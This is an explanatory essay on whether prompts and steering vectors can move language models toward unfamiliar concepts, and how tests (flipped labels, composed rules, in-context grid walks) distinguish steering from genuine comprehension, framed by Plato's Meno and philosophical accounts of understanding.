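# Can language models be steered toward concepts they do not understand, and how can steering be told from comprehension?

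## What is steering, and what would count as understanding?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Steering means moving its output toward a concept from outside. People usually do this through the text they give the model, called the prompt or context, and sometimes by changing the numbers it computes as it runs. A steered model can write fluently about an idea that was absent from its training, that its training contradicts, or that has no content at all. Whether the model understands the idea at all is a separate question, which philosophers were asking about people long before language models existed.

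In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long for a slave boy who has had no lessons in geometry. Its area is four square feet, and Socrates asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says they would clearly be twice as long. Socrates has him count, and he finds that a square with four-foot sides has an area of sixteen square feet, not eight. The boy then tries three feet, gets nine, and admits that he does not know.

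Then Socrates takes over the drawing. He puts four of the original squares together into one large square and draws a line from corner to corner across each, so that the four lines enclose a tilted square in the middle. When he asks how large the tilted square is, the boy says he does not understand. So Socrates breaks the question into smaller ones. He asks whether each line cuts its square in half, and how many of these halves lie inside the tilted square and how many in the original. The boy answers four and two, and says that four is twice two. The tilted square therefore has an area of eight square feet, and the boy can point to the line that produces it. Socrates tells him that the professors call this line the diagonal.

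Plato's Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing, but he also denies that the boy now knows the answer. He says the boy has true opinions that have just been stirred up in him, "like a dream", and will understand the matter exactly only after repeated questioning on the same points "in a variety of forms". Socrates goes on to argue that the boy's soul held the knowledge before birth, but the distinction between opinion and knowledge doesn't depend on that claim. The boy still lacks *episteme*, which translators usually render as "knowledge". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars now prefer "understanding", because episteme involves seeing how things are connected and not merely holding a number of truths.

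Socrates was right to be cautious. Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, took educated adults and adolescents through the same dialogue. The vast majority made the same mistakes as the boy at the same points. Although the participants followed every question through to the answer, including the argument about the diagonal, almost half of them then failed to double a square of a different size.

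### What a prompt changes and what it leaves alone

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris". The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

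The calculation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the token that came next in a large body of text, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Later stages adjust the same weights to make the model follow instructions and solve problems. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

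A prompt is only input to this calculation. If a user tells a model that a "dralk" is a teaspoon, the model will use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. A new conversation won't include the definition unless the software has saved it and added it to the new prompt. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes only from examples or descriptions in the prompt. Researchers first noted it in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts. Newer systems also write out intermediate steps before their final answer, a technique that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits with significant gains in capability. Those steps become part of the context, so text that a current model has just produced also helps steer it.

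Changing the prompt can change which solution a model gives, even though its weights stay the same. In an experiment that the University of Cambridge describes in *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, two education researchers, Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides, gave Plato's problem of doubling a square to ChatGPT-4, now an old model. They expected it to recite the famous solution, which uses the square's diagonal. It used algebra instead, even after they complained that its answer was only approximate. It gave the diagonal solution after they said they were disappointed that it could not give an "elegant and exact" answer. Yet the model could describe Plato's text perfectly well when they asked about it, so the solution had been available all along.

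Marco and Stylianides then asked for a rectangle of twice the area and the same proportions. After some pressing, ChatGPT claimed that no geometrical solution was available, because the diagonal of a rectangle does not work. ChatGPT was right about the diagonal, but one can build a square on each of two adjacent sides of the rectangle and use the diagonals of those squares as the new sides, which is Socrates' construction done twice.

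To make a prediction from a prompt, a language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then transforms the result. A token's vector at a given layer is its internal representation there. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", but has different vectors a few layers later because attention has mixed in the neighbouring word. A prompt changes the representations of the tokens after it in the same way. Researchers can also change the vectors directly by adding a steering vector, a direction that pushes the output toward a concept.

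Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked what change to the weights would have had the same effect as a prompt. Their simplest case has one block and one token. Write *a* for the attention layer's output without the prompt and *a* + *δ* for its output with the prompt, so that *δ* is everything the prompt contributes. The next step multiplies this output by a weight matrix *W*. Now add to *W* the matrix

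Δ*W* = (*Wδ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Since *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖², multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *Wδ*, so (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W*(*a* + *δ*). The altered weights without the prompt give the same result as the original weights with it. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to newer designs and confirms it on Gemma 3, a Google model, which generated the same tokens as before with the prompt removed and the weights patched.

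The identity is too general to prove that a model learns from a prompt much as it learns from training. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the weights of a model before training. Gibberish fed to an untrained network therefore "updates" it in the same sense. The computer also runs only the ordinary calculation and never changes the weights. The patch depends on *a*, so it applies to one token in one place and the model could not use it elsewhere. Dherin and colleagues do show that in a simplified model, with weights chosen for the purpose, the implicit change equals one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. So something that deserves to be called learning can happen inside a prompt, but the equivalence alone is not enough to determine when it has.

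### Five kinds of unfamiliar concept

An unfamiliar concept is one that pre-training did not supply, or supplied only as something false. That covers some very different situations.

- A new word for a known idea. The "dralk" above is an example. Swapping one word for another is all the model has to do.
- A new combination of known ideas. Imagine a library that lends each book only to someone taller than its last borrower. Every part is ordinary, but the whole has a consequence that the rule does not state: each book sooner or later reaches the tallest member and can never go out again.
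- A rule that contradicts a known one. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of distance and not with the square. Doubling the distance would then cut the force to an eighth, where every textbook in the training data has a quarter. The model's prior, meaning what it expects from training before it reads the prompt, pulls toward the wrong answer.
- An idea with a structure new to the model. To a model whose training text stopped in the mid-nineteenth century, "at the same time" relates two events. In Einstein's relativity it relates two events and an observer, and no substitution of words gets from one to the other.
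- An empty term. Let the "tonal depth" of a contract be the degree to which its clauses resonate with their own weight. This sounds like a definition, and it settles no case whatever.

The sorting depends on the model, since Einstein's idea is familiar to any current one. Its boundary is also unclear, because someone could argue that every new structure is a combination of old parts if the parts are small enough, and it is hard to say how small the parts should be allowed to get.

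A dispute about human testimony helps explain why it matters whether a concept is new or only renamed. The classicist Myles Burnyeat held that telling people something can pass on knowledge but does not pass on understanding in the same way. The philosopher Stephen Grimm replies with an everyday case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which you ask why I am late, I say "traffic", and you understand. This works because you already have the concepts you need to make sense of the answer. A prompt is a kind of testimony, and a model already has the concepts needed to make sense of a renamed teaspoon but may lack those needed for a new structure.

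### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills offers an account of understanding that lends itself to testing. In *Understanding Why* (2015) she describes it as "cognitive control" over the relation between a fact and its reason. Someone might accept on another's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the needy, and still have only a dim sense of what the second claim has to do with the first. The missing part, for Hills, is a set of abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* takes six of them from an earlier paper of hers, where *p* is the fact and *q* the reason for it:

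1. to follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. to explain *p* in one's own words;
3. to draw the conclusion *p* from the information that *q*;
4. to draw a similar conclusion *p*′ from a similar reason *q*′;
5. to give the reason *q* when told that *p*;
6. to give the reason *q*′ when told that *p*′.

In the *Meno*, *p* is that the square on the diagonal has twice the area of the original square, and *q* is that the diagonal halves the original and the new square contains four such halves. The boy follows the explanation and draws the conclusion in small steps. Socrates never asks him to explain it himself or to try another square. Hills treats all six abilities as necessary, but allows that people have them to different degrees and that some cases may require further abilities.

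The six are not equally informative about a language model. A prompt that introduces a concept often contains both the fact and the reason, and sometimes the explanation that links them. A model can then copy either one and explain the link "in its own words" by paraphrasing, which language models do extremely well. But copying cannot supply the conclusion, or the reason, in a case that the prompt leaves open. Socrates' demand for varied questions amounts to much the same thing.

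Understanding a concept also includes the ability to notice when something has gone wrong with it. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, counts correcting small mistakes in one's own picture of a subject as part of understanding it. This ability matters most for empty terms, where the only competent response is to notice that nothing follows from the definition.

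A model counts as comprehending an unfamiliar concept to the extent that it can apply, extend, explain and check the concept in cases the prompt did not settle.

For invented rules, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, the criterion requires only what Wayne Riggs calls intelligibility, a grasp of how a set of claims fits together whether or not they are true. A conspiracy theorist, for example, can have it. Answers are judged right or wrong by the rule as stated. Most philosophers would object to calling this understanding, because they hold that one cannot understand what is false.

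Others dispute Hills's account. Emily Sullivan argues that abilities do not distinguish understanding from plain knowledge, since even knowing that a traffic light is red requires being able to track its colour. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow for ethics, where first-hand experience also matters. Christoph Kelp imagines an omniscient being who understands everything but never draws an inference. These objections do not much weaken the criterion as a test. Sullivan is disputing what understanding consists in, and Kelp's being could presumably draw the inferences if asked. There is also disagreement about whether behaviour can ever establish understanding, and Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, accordingly separate what understanding is from how one could tell that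 a model has it.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a domain as a set of questions and understanding as the ability to answer them satisfactorily. The set is nearly always too large to test in full, so a tester has to sample. An explanation from the model can make the sample cover more, because it implicitly answers many similar questions, but only if the model's other answers agree with it.

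### Three outcomes

In a test of whether a model understands cubic gravity, the weakest result is that the model adopts only the vocabulary. It writes "cubic gravity" in the right places and remarks that distant bodies barely attract one another, but it could get all of this from the wording of the prompt.

Or it can apply the rule. Asked about triple the distance, it answers one twenty-seventh and not one ninth.

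In the strongest case, the model has connected the concept with the rest of what it knows. One test is to ask how the length of a planet's year depends on its distance from the star, for circular orbits, when the prompt doesn't mention years. In the real solar system, the year grows with the distance to the power of three halves, which is Kepler's third law and appears in many textbooks. Under cubic gravity it grows with the square of the distance, and a model has to combine the new rule with ordinary mechanics to work that out. If it writes "three halves", it has fallen back on the old law, even though it may have got the one twenty-seventh right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the everyday example of mechanics who understand engines and can make sense of one they have never seen.

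How much each outcome proves depends on the concept. If "dralk" is just a new name for a teaspoon, a model can use what it already knows about teaspoons, so reasoning well about dralks shows little more than that it can substitute a word. With an empty term such as "tonal depth", the model can only adopt the vocabulary. If it ranks three contracts by tonal depth, it has made up the ranking, however sensible its reasons sound.

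## How can a prompt move a model toward an idea it does not grasp?

One explanation of how a model can rank contracts by an empty term such as "tonal depth" starts with pre-training. A document usually stays one type, such as a biography or a recipe, so a model will predict the next word better if it can infer the type. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt. In their example, the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody trained it on lists like this one, but short biographies often give a person's nationality after the name, and the examples in the prompt indicate that pattern.

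Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept. If *c* stands for a concept, the model's prediction is

p(next | prompt) = Σ_c p(next | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

A token's probability given a prompt can be written as a sum over the concepts from pre-training. Each term is the probability the token would have if that concept governed the text, multiplied by the probability of the concept given the prompt. A prompt that changes the probabilities of the concepts changes how much weight each one gets.

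Bayes' rule gives the size of the change a prompt makes. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. A current model has seen plenty of text about phlogiston in training, but it normally describes fire in terms of oxygen. Suppose the prior odds of phlogiston chemistry against modern chemistry are 1 to 1,000, and each sentence in the prompt is four times as probable in a phlogiston text as in a modern one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by four, the likelihood ratio. After one sentence the odds are 4 to 1,000, and after five they are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. The probability of phlogiston goes from 20% after four sentences to 51% after five and 80% after six, so the output can seem to switch suddenly.

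This calculation doesn't require a grasp of phlogiston. The model only has to shift toward a kind of text it can already continue. The same would be true of tonal depth, which is an empty idea. Its definition resembles the start of an essay in legal criticism, so the prompt makes that kind of essay more probable, and such essays contain rankings with reasons.

### What reweighting cannot reach

If the prior odds of a concept are zero, multiplying them by four leaves them at zero, however many examples the prompt contains. The proof by Xie and colleagues therefore assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those from pre-training. They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts, each a set of probabilities for which symbol follows which. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt when they came from one of these five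 concepts, but in-context learning failed when they came from five new random concepts.

Prompts cannot steer a model to some targets, even when its training covered all their components. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. A short prefix of tuned vectors, used in place of ordinary tokens, made a network a near-perfect predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. But no prefix could properly prepare it for a coin that was equally likely to be a 20% coin or an 80% coin. A prompt acts as evidence about the coin's bias, and more evidence concentrates the network's predictions on a single bias, so a prompt cannot rule out every other bias while keeping 20% and 80% equally likely. Changing the network's weights can overcome this limit.

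Zero prior is much harder to identify in a large language model. Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody can easily say what counts as substantially new at the scale of leading models. A network can also learn tasks beyond those it trained on. In the experiments of *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) had to use examples to infer the rule linking inputs to a number. When training included enough different rules, though still a finite number, the networks could learn new ones from a prompt, which Bayesian inference over the training rules alone does not fully explain. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a similar transition. As the training rules became more varied, networks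 went from handling only rules like those in training to handling the whole space of rules.

So a model can use a procedure it learned from its training text to reach an idea that the text doesn't contain. The argument from zero prior holds for an ideal Bayesian predictor with a fixed list of concepts, but real models only approximate one.

### Composing known parts

A second reply is that a model can build a new concept out of old ones. Xie and colleagues themselves suggest that a model might reach some unseen concepts by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying and reordering. Hahn (2023) goes further in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* and argues that in-context learning as a whole relies on recombining operations found in ordinary language.

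*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) is the most recent account of how the two ideas fit together. A model cannot select a task that has zero probability under its training, but it may still carry out the task as a series of steps that it can select, using the result of each step as input to the next. The library that lends each book only to someone taller than its last borrower is an example. A model may never have come across this rule, but it can look up the last borrower, compare the two heights, and allow or refuse the loan.

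The drawback is that errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. One badly learned step can make an otherwise easy plan fail. Tong and colleagues also take the plan as given and do not ask how a model would find it. This matters for judging comprehension because, if the prompt spells out the steps, its author has already worked out how to combine them.

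They treat new names separately. An Indian English speaker may write "revert" to mean "reply", while a model trained on computer code associates the word with undoing a change. A single odd word pushes the model toward the wrong task by a fixed amount, while each additional example adds evidence for the right one, so in their theory enough examples outweigh the word. If each example comes with a different odd label, the misleading pushes can add up too. Consistently using "dralk" to mean a teaspoon should therefore be an easy case.

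Reweighting and composing can both produce fluent text in the right vocabulary, so telling them apart requires a task where they lead to different answers. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of words with arbitrary symbols attached. An asterisk in front means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign at the end means "swap the two words". The prompt gives examples but never states these rules. For "Rich Humble" with both symbols, the right answer is "Proud Poor". A model that matches the question to one familiar operation would answer "Poor Proud" or "Humble Rich".

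Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models on nine combined tasks of this type. The models often performed just one of the two operations. Extra examples of the single operations usually made the results worse, although they ought to help anyone who is combining the two. For instance, the average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per operation went from 2 to 30. In the task with opposites and swaps, more examples of one operation made the models more likely to perform only that one, as one would expect if they were choosing between tasks. More examples of the combined task helped, as did rewriting the simple examples to mark which step was missing. The 12 models are well behind the best current ones, so the experiment is more useful as a design than as a measure of what models can do now.

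The same reasoning applies to the length of a planet's year if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. A model that combines the parts of the rule should answer that the year grows as the square of the planet's distance, while one that falls back on the most probable concept would give Kepler's power of three halves. As a further check, we can change the rule so that gravity weakens with the fourth power of distance. A model that is really combining the parts should then change its answer to a power of five halves.

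### When the meaning of a prompt hardly matters

In some early experiments, prompts worked even when their content was wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, prompts with 16 solved examples, such as sentences labelled positive or negative. They then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

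Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example sentences with unrelated text, most set-ups lost 3 to 16 points. When they removed the pairing of sentences with labels, the models did hardly better than with no examples. Apparently the examples served mainly to show the kind of text and answer involved, and the models had already learned in pre-training to link a glowing review with the word "positive". This fits the Bayesian account well, since the example sentences are themselves evidence of what the task is.

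Random labels are a fairly easy test, however. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the examples don't consistently support any other rule. Some effects were also larger than average. The model GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial sentences.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked the same question about instructions. The task was to decide whether one passage follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates. Some described the task correctly, some described a different task, and some were irrelevant, including a remark about what happens to stock if bonito flakes boil too long. They gave GPT-3 solved examples in the prompt and fine-tuned the smaller models on them. In both cases, the irrelevant templates worked about as well as the correct ones.

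Without any examples, T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a prompt that asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the passages were grammatical, so a model that did as the second prompt asked would have answered yes every time and scored only 52.7%.

Ignoring the instructions can't fully explain how the models behaved in Webson and Pavlick's study, because most models did worse when the template contained no words of its own, and T0++ without examples did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind. The answer words mattered even more than the instruction. When "no" had to stand for "yes" and "yes" for "no", one small model's median accuracy was 22 points lower after 32 training examples.

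A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used its prompt's meaning if the model would have given the same answer anyway. A better test uses a prompt whose meaning calls for a different answer from the one pre-training favours.

### Flipped labels

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using prompts that labelled every positive sentence "negative" and every negative one "positive". They graded the answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score far below 50%. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 90.3% with normal labels and 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped answer in more than three quarters of cases. Small models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

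The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could not rely on the labels' meaning. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost little. Training Google's PaLM models to follow instructions, known as instruction tuning, made them better at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. With all labels reversed, accuracy measured against the original labels fell as low as 31% for an ordinary PaLM model, but no instruction-tuned version fell below chance. Instruction tuning probably doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which did follow reversed labels, also belonged to a family of instruction-tuned models.

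Later results make size look like only part of the explanation.

- *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse on flipped labels than on normal ones, even with as many examples as the context could hold.
- Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with between 1 and 12 billion weights. After eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped answer for 51.6% of the reviews in one sentiment dataset and 52.6% in another. That is about what a coin toss would give, although the same model classified more than 90% of them correctly when the labels were normal.
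- In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, all the models learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given passage. They included some with little more than a billion weights.

The Bayesian account suggests one way to reconcile these findings. Eight examples may be too few to outweigh a strong prior about the word "positive", but enough to outweigh a weak one. If so, a model that fails to follow a new rule after a few examples might still be able to follow it with more. Measuring how its answers change as examples are added would test this.

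### Prompts and steering vectors on one scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied both the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of a steering vector. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, such as a psychopath and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 of the persona's answers to questions of the form "Is this something you would say?" The researchers then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question.

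To make a steering vector, they ran the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaged its internal representations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. They added a multiple *m* of this vector to the representations in one layer. Their formula for the result is

log odds of the persona = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt and *γ* is how much evidence an example provides. If *α* is above zero, the exponent makes the hundredth example add less than the first. The constant *a* converts the strength of the steering vector into the same units. So examples count as evidence, while the steering vector shifts the prior by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues call the resulting probability the model's belief in a concept, but they measure how the model answers.

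In the phlogiston example, *b* is log(1/1,000), *γ* is log 4, and both *α* and *m* are zero. The odds are even when *N* is about 5, as before. If *α* were one half, overcoming the same prior would take about 25 examples. A steering vector that cancelled half of the prior disadvantage would reduce that number to about 6. Because the terms add, a steering vector can replace a large part of the prompt.

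The formula has four constants, which the researchers fitted to part of the data. Its predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. Its predictions of how many examples were needed to reach even odds correlated with the actual numbers at 0.97. The researchers found a similar pattern when the labels for financial sentences swapped meanings, which supports the idea that flipping depends partly on having enough evidence.

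These predictions are very good for average behaviour in models of 7 to 9 billion weights, on concepts that a yes-or-no answer can capture. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that steering may sometimes fail because the model does not represent the concept, in which case no amount of steering can raise its belief in it. This is the zero-prior problem inside the network. A high belief in this sense also does not amount to comprehension, because a model can give a nihilist's answers to a thousand questions without being able to say what would follow if nihilism were true.

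Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied how an instruction changes a model's internal representations. They showed a model the same set of short stories twice, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" This gave one vector per story for each question. They then looked for a single mathematical operation that would turn all the vectors from the first question into those from the second. They did this for three language models and three models that also process images, on six datasets.

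The simplest operation is to add the same vector to every representation, which is what a steering vector does. This accounted for the largest share of the change. But it leaves the distances between the stories unchanged, so it cannot bring the sad stories closer to one another. That required an operation that mixes the dimensions of the vectors, as an affine map does (a matrix multiplication plus a shift). An affine map came close to reproducing the grouping by emotion, and more complicated operations added little.

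Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the operations affected behaviour. They ran the model with the topic question, replaced the last token's representation in one layer with its transformed version, and let the model continue. Even adding a constant vector moved many answers toward answers to the emotion question, and each more flexible operation brought them closer. The constant vectors in Bigelow's experiments may have worked so well because a yes-or-no answer needs movement in only one direction, whereas sorting stories by several emotions requires rearranging the representations.

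An affine map can only rearrange information already in the vectors. If it can group the stories by emotion, the model must have represented their emotions to some extent even when the prompt was about topics. The instruction brought out this existing distinction. All the prompts in the study concerned familiar attributes such as emotion, style and number, so the study cannot show whether a prompt could create a distinction the model lacked, or whether the model would then use it.

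## When a model forms a new concept internally, can it use it or describe it?

A prompt can create a distinction that a model did not have before. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk across the grid, moving at each step to a neighbouring word above, below or to the side, and gave the model, Llama-3.1-8B, only the resulting list of words. The model had to continue the list with a word that the walk could reach next. Because the words were placed at random, the model could not have learned which ones were neighbours during pre-training.

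Park and colleagues averaged the model's internal representations of each word over its recent appearances, and plotted the averages along the two dimensions where they varied most. As the walk went on, the 16 points gradually formed a grid, with each word near its neighbours from the hidden grid.

To measure the match without relying on a picture, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. It is low when neighbours lie close together. But it is also low when all the words lie close together, so Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words:

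E = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average representation of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

For example, three words might sit on a line, with "sand" between "apple" and "math", and each might be represented by a single number. If apple is at 0, sand at 1 and math at 2, the squared distances add up to 1 + 1 for the neighbouring pairs and 1 + 1 + 4 for all three pairs, so the normalised energy is 2/6, or 0.33. If apple is at 0, sand at 2 and math at 1, the neighbouring pairs add up to 4 + 1 and the energy is 5/6, or 0.83. Placing the words at random gives 0.67 on average, because two of the three pairs are neighbours.

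In Park and colleagues' experiment, the energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. They concluded that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict.

They also tried words that already have an order. They shuffled the days of the week around a ring, so that Monday might sit between Thursday and Saturday, and gave the model sequences drawn from the ring. The two strongest dimensions of the representations kept the calendar order, and the shuffled order appeared only in the next two. Even so, the model's predictions followed the shuffled order once it had seen enough examples.

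### By-product or mechanism?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation of the grid. Some of a model's attention components, called previous-token heads, add information about the preceding word to each word. Others, called induction heads, find earlier places where the current word occurred and copy the word that came next. If "apple sand" has occurred once, the model can predict "sand" the next time it reaches "apple". In a random walk, every word copied this way is a legal next move, so the model can do the task without a map of the grid.

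Results from switching off attention heads support this account. With every head on, Llama-3.1-8B gave about 90% of its probability to legal moves. This fell to about 60% without the top four induction heads, and to about 30% without the top 32 previous-token heads. Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, lowered it only to about 85%.

The grid itself could be a side effect of previous-token heads, which over a long walk roughly add to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. The three words on a line show how this could happen. If their vectors start out unrelated and equally far apart, the energy is 0.67. Adding the neighbours' average turns apple into apple + sand, math into math + sand, and sand into sand + (apple + math)/2, which is exactly halfway between the other two. This single step lowers the energy to 0.33, the value for evenly spaced words on a line.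 The same step turned 16 random vectors into a visible four-by-four grid.

The account has a gap, as its author concedes, because previous-token heads work from the start of a walk but the grid only becomes clear much later. The model also seems to make some use of this geometry, although it does most of the task without the three dimensions that carry most of the grid. When Ransome erased those dimensions in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, the probability on legal moves fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Erasing three random dimensions made no difference.

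Predicting the next step is a poor test of whether a model has grasped the layout, because the model can achieve most of its accuracy by copying.

### The same grid with a different question

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the grid for anything else. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it causally affects the model's response. They call it inert if researchers can read it from the model's internal state but the model does not use it.

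Their first test changed the task only slightly. A chat model receives a conversation as a user's message followed by its own reply, with a few formatting tokens in between. In the prefilled condition, the researchers began the model's reply with the walk, so the next token was the next step. In the instruction condition, they put the walk in the user's message and asked for the next word, so the model had to answer a few tokens after the walk ended. They tested three of Google's Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, with 1,000 arrangements of the words.

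The models reliably gave a legal move in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, even with walks of 1,500 words. Yet their representations matched the hidden layout about equally well in both conditions, if anything slightly better in the instruction condition. Copying would explain the difference in performance quite well, because a model that has just read "apple" can look up what followed "apple" before, whereas a model that has just read a formatting token must first find the right word earlier in the text.

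The second test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, requires the model to use the grid's layout. Suppose one column of the grid reads "apple", "sand", "math", "opera" from top to bottom. A one-step rule maps "apple" to "sand", and a two-step rule maps "apple" to "math". The model reads a walk, then up to ten pairs of words that follow the rule, and must then give the partner of a new word. "Apple" and "sand" have appeared next to each other in the walk, but "apple" and "math" never have, so the model can't apply the two-step rule by recalling what came after "apple".

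One-step rules are easier to guess, because a model could name any word that had appeared next to the one in question. That guess would be right 31% to 33% of the time on the grids and 52% to 53% on lines, where most words have only two neighbours. The open models did poorly overall. On the four-by-four grid they got about 40% right with both rules, which for the one-step rule is only slightly better than guessing this way.

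Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had failed because they could not work out the rule from the examples. They gave the models the coordinates of every word, and accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75% for some models on the four-by-four grid, so working out the rule was not the main obstacle. They then compared representations of the same words in the walk and in the example pairs. The words had a higher Dirichlet energy in the pairs, so their representations reflected the grid less strongly at the point in the prompt where the model needed it.

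Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on part of the test. The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models walks of 1,500 words. Some models handled one-step and two-step rules on lines reasonably well, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. When the prompt described the grid explicitly, the two Gemini models made almost no mistakes.

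The Gemini models could also often describe the kind of structure behind a walk. They usually mentioned a grid of the right size, which was all the lenient grading required. But saying that 16 words form a four-by-four grid is much less specific than saying where each word goes. Even when the prompt gave the grid's size and explained that the examples linked one position to another, the reasoning models made some mistakes.

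### Do newer models still fail?

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, repeated the two-step task with newer models and added solved problems to the prompt. Each solved problem had its own walk, example pairs and answer, with the words arranged differently from those in the final question. Lepori and colleagues had also tried a few solved problems, all with the same arrangement of words, but models still did poorly.

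All the models improved with up to 32 solved problems. GPT-6.1-Terra, the strongest performer, got more than 80% right. The solved problems helped even when their layouts had a different shape from the one in the question.

Some of this improvement comes from ruling out words already used. On a four-by-four grid, the two-step rule sorts the 16 words into eight pairs. Six example pairs use 12 words, and the question uses a thirteenth. Only three candidates remain, so a model that guesses among them will be right a third of the time without knowing the layout. Models could do the same in the test by Lepori and colleagues, which makes the models' 40% on the two-step rule look even weaker.

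Matsutani and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the walk in the final question, which destroys the information about the grid but leaves elimination possible. Three small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. The three commercial models, including GPT-6.1-Terra, did clearly worse, so they must have been using the walk. When their answer was one of the three candidates left after elimination, it was also right more often than the one-third expected from guessing.

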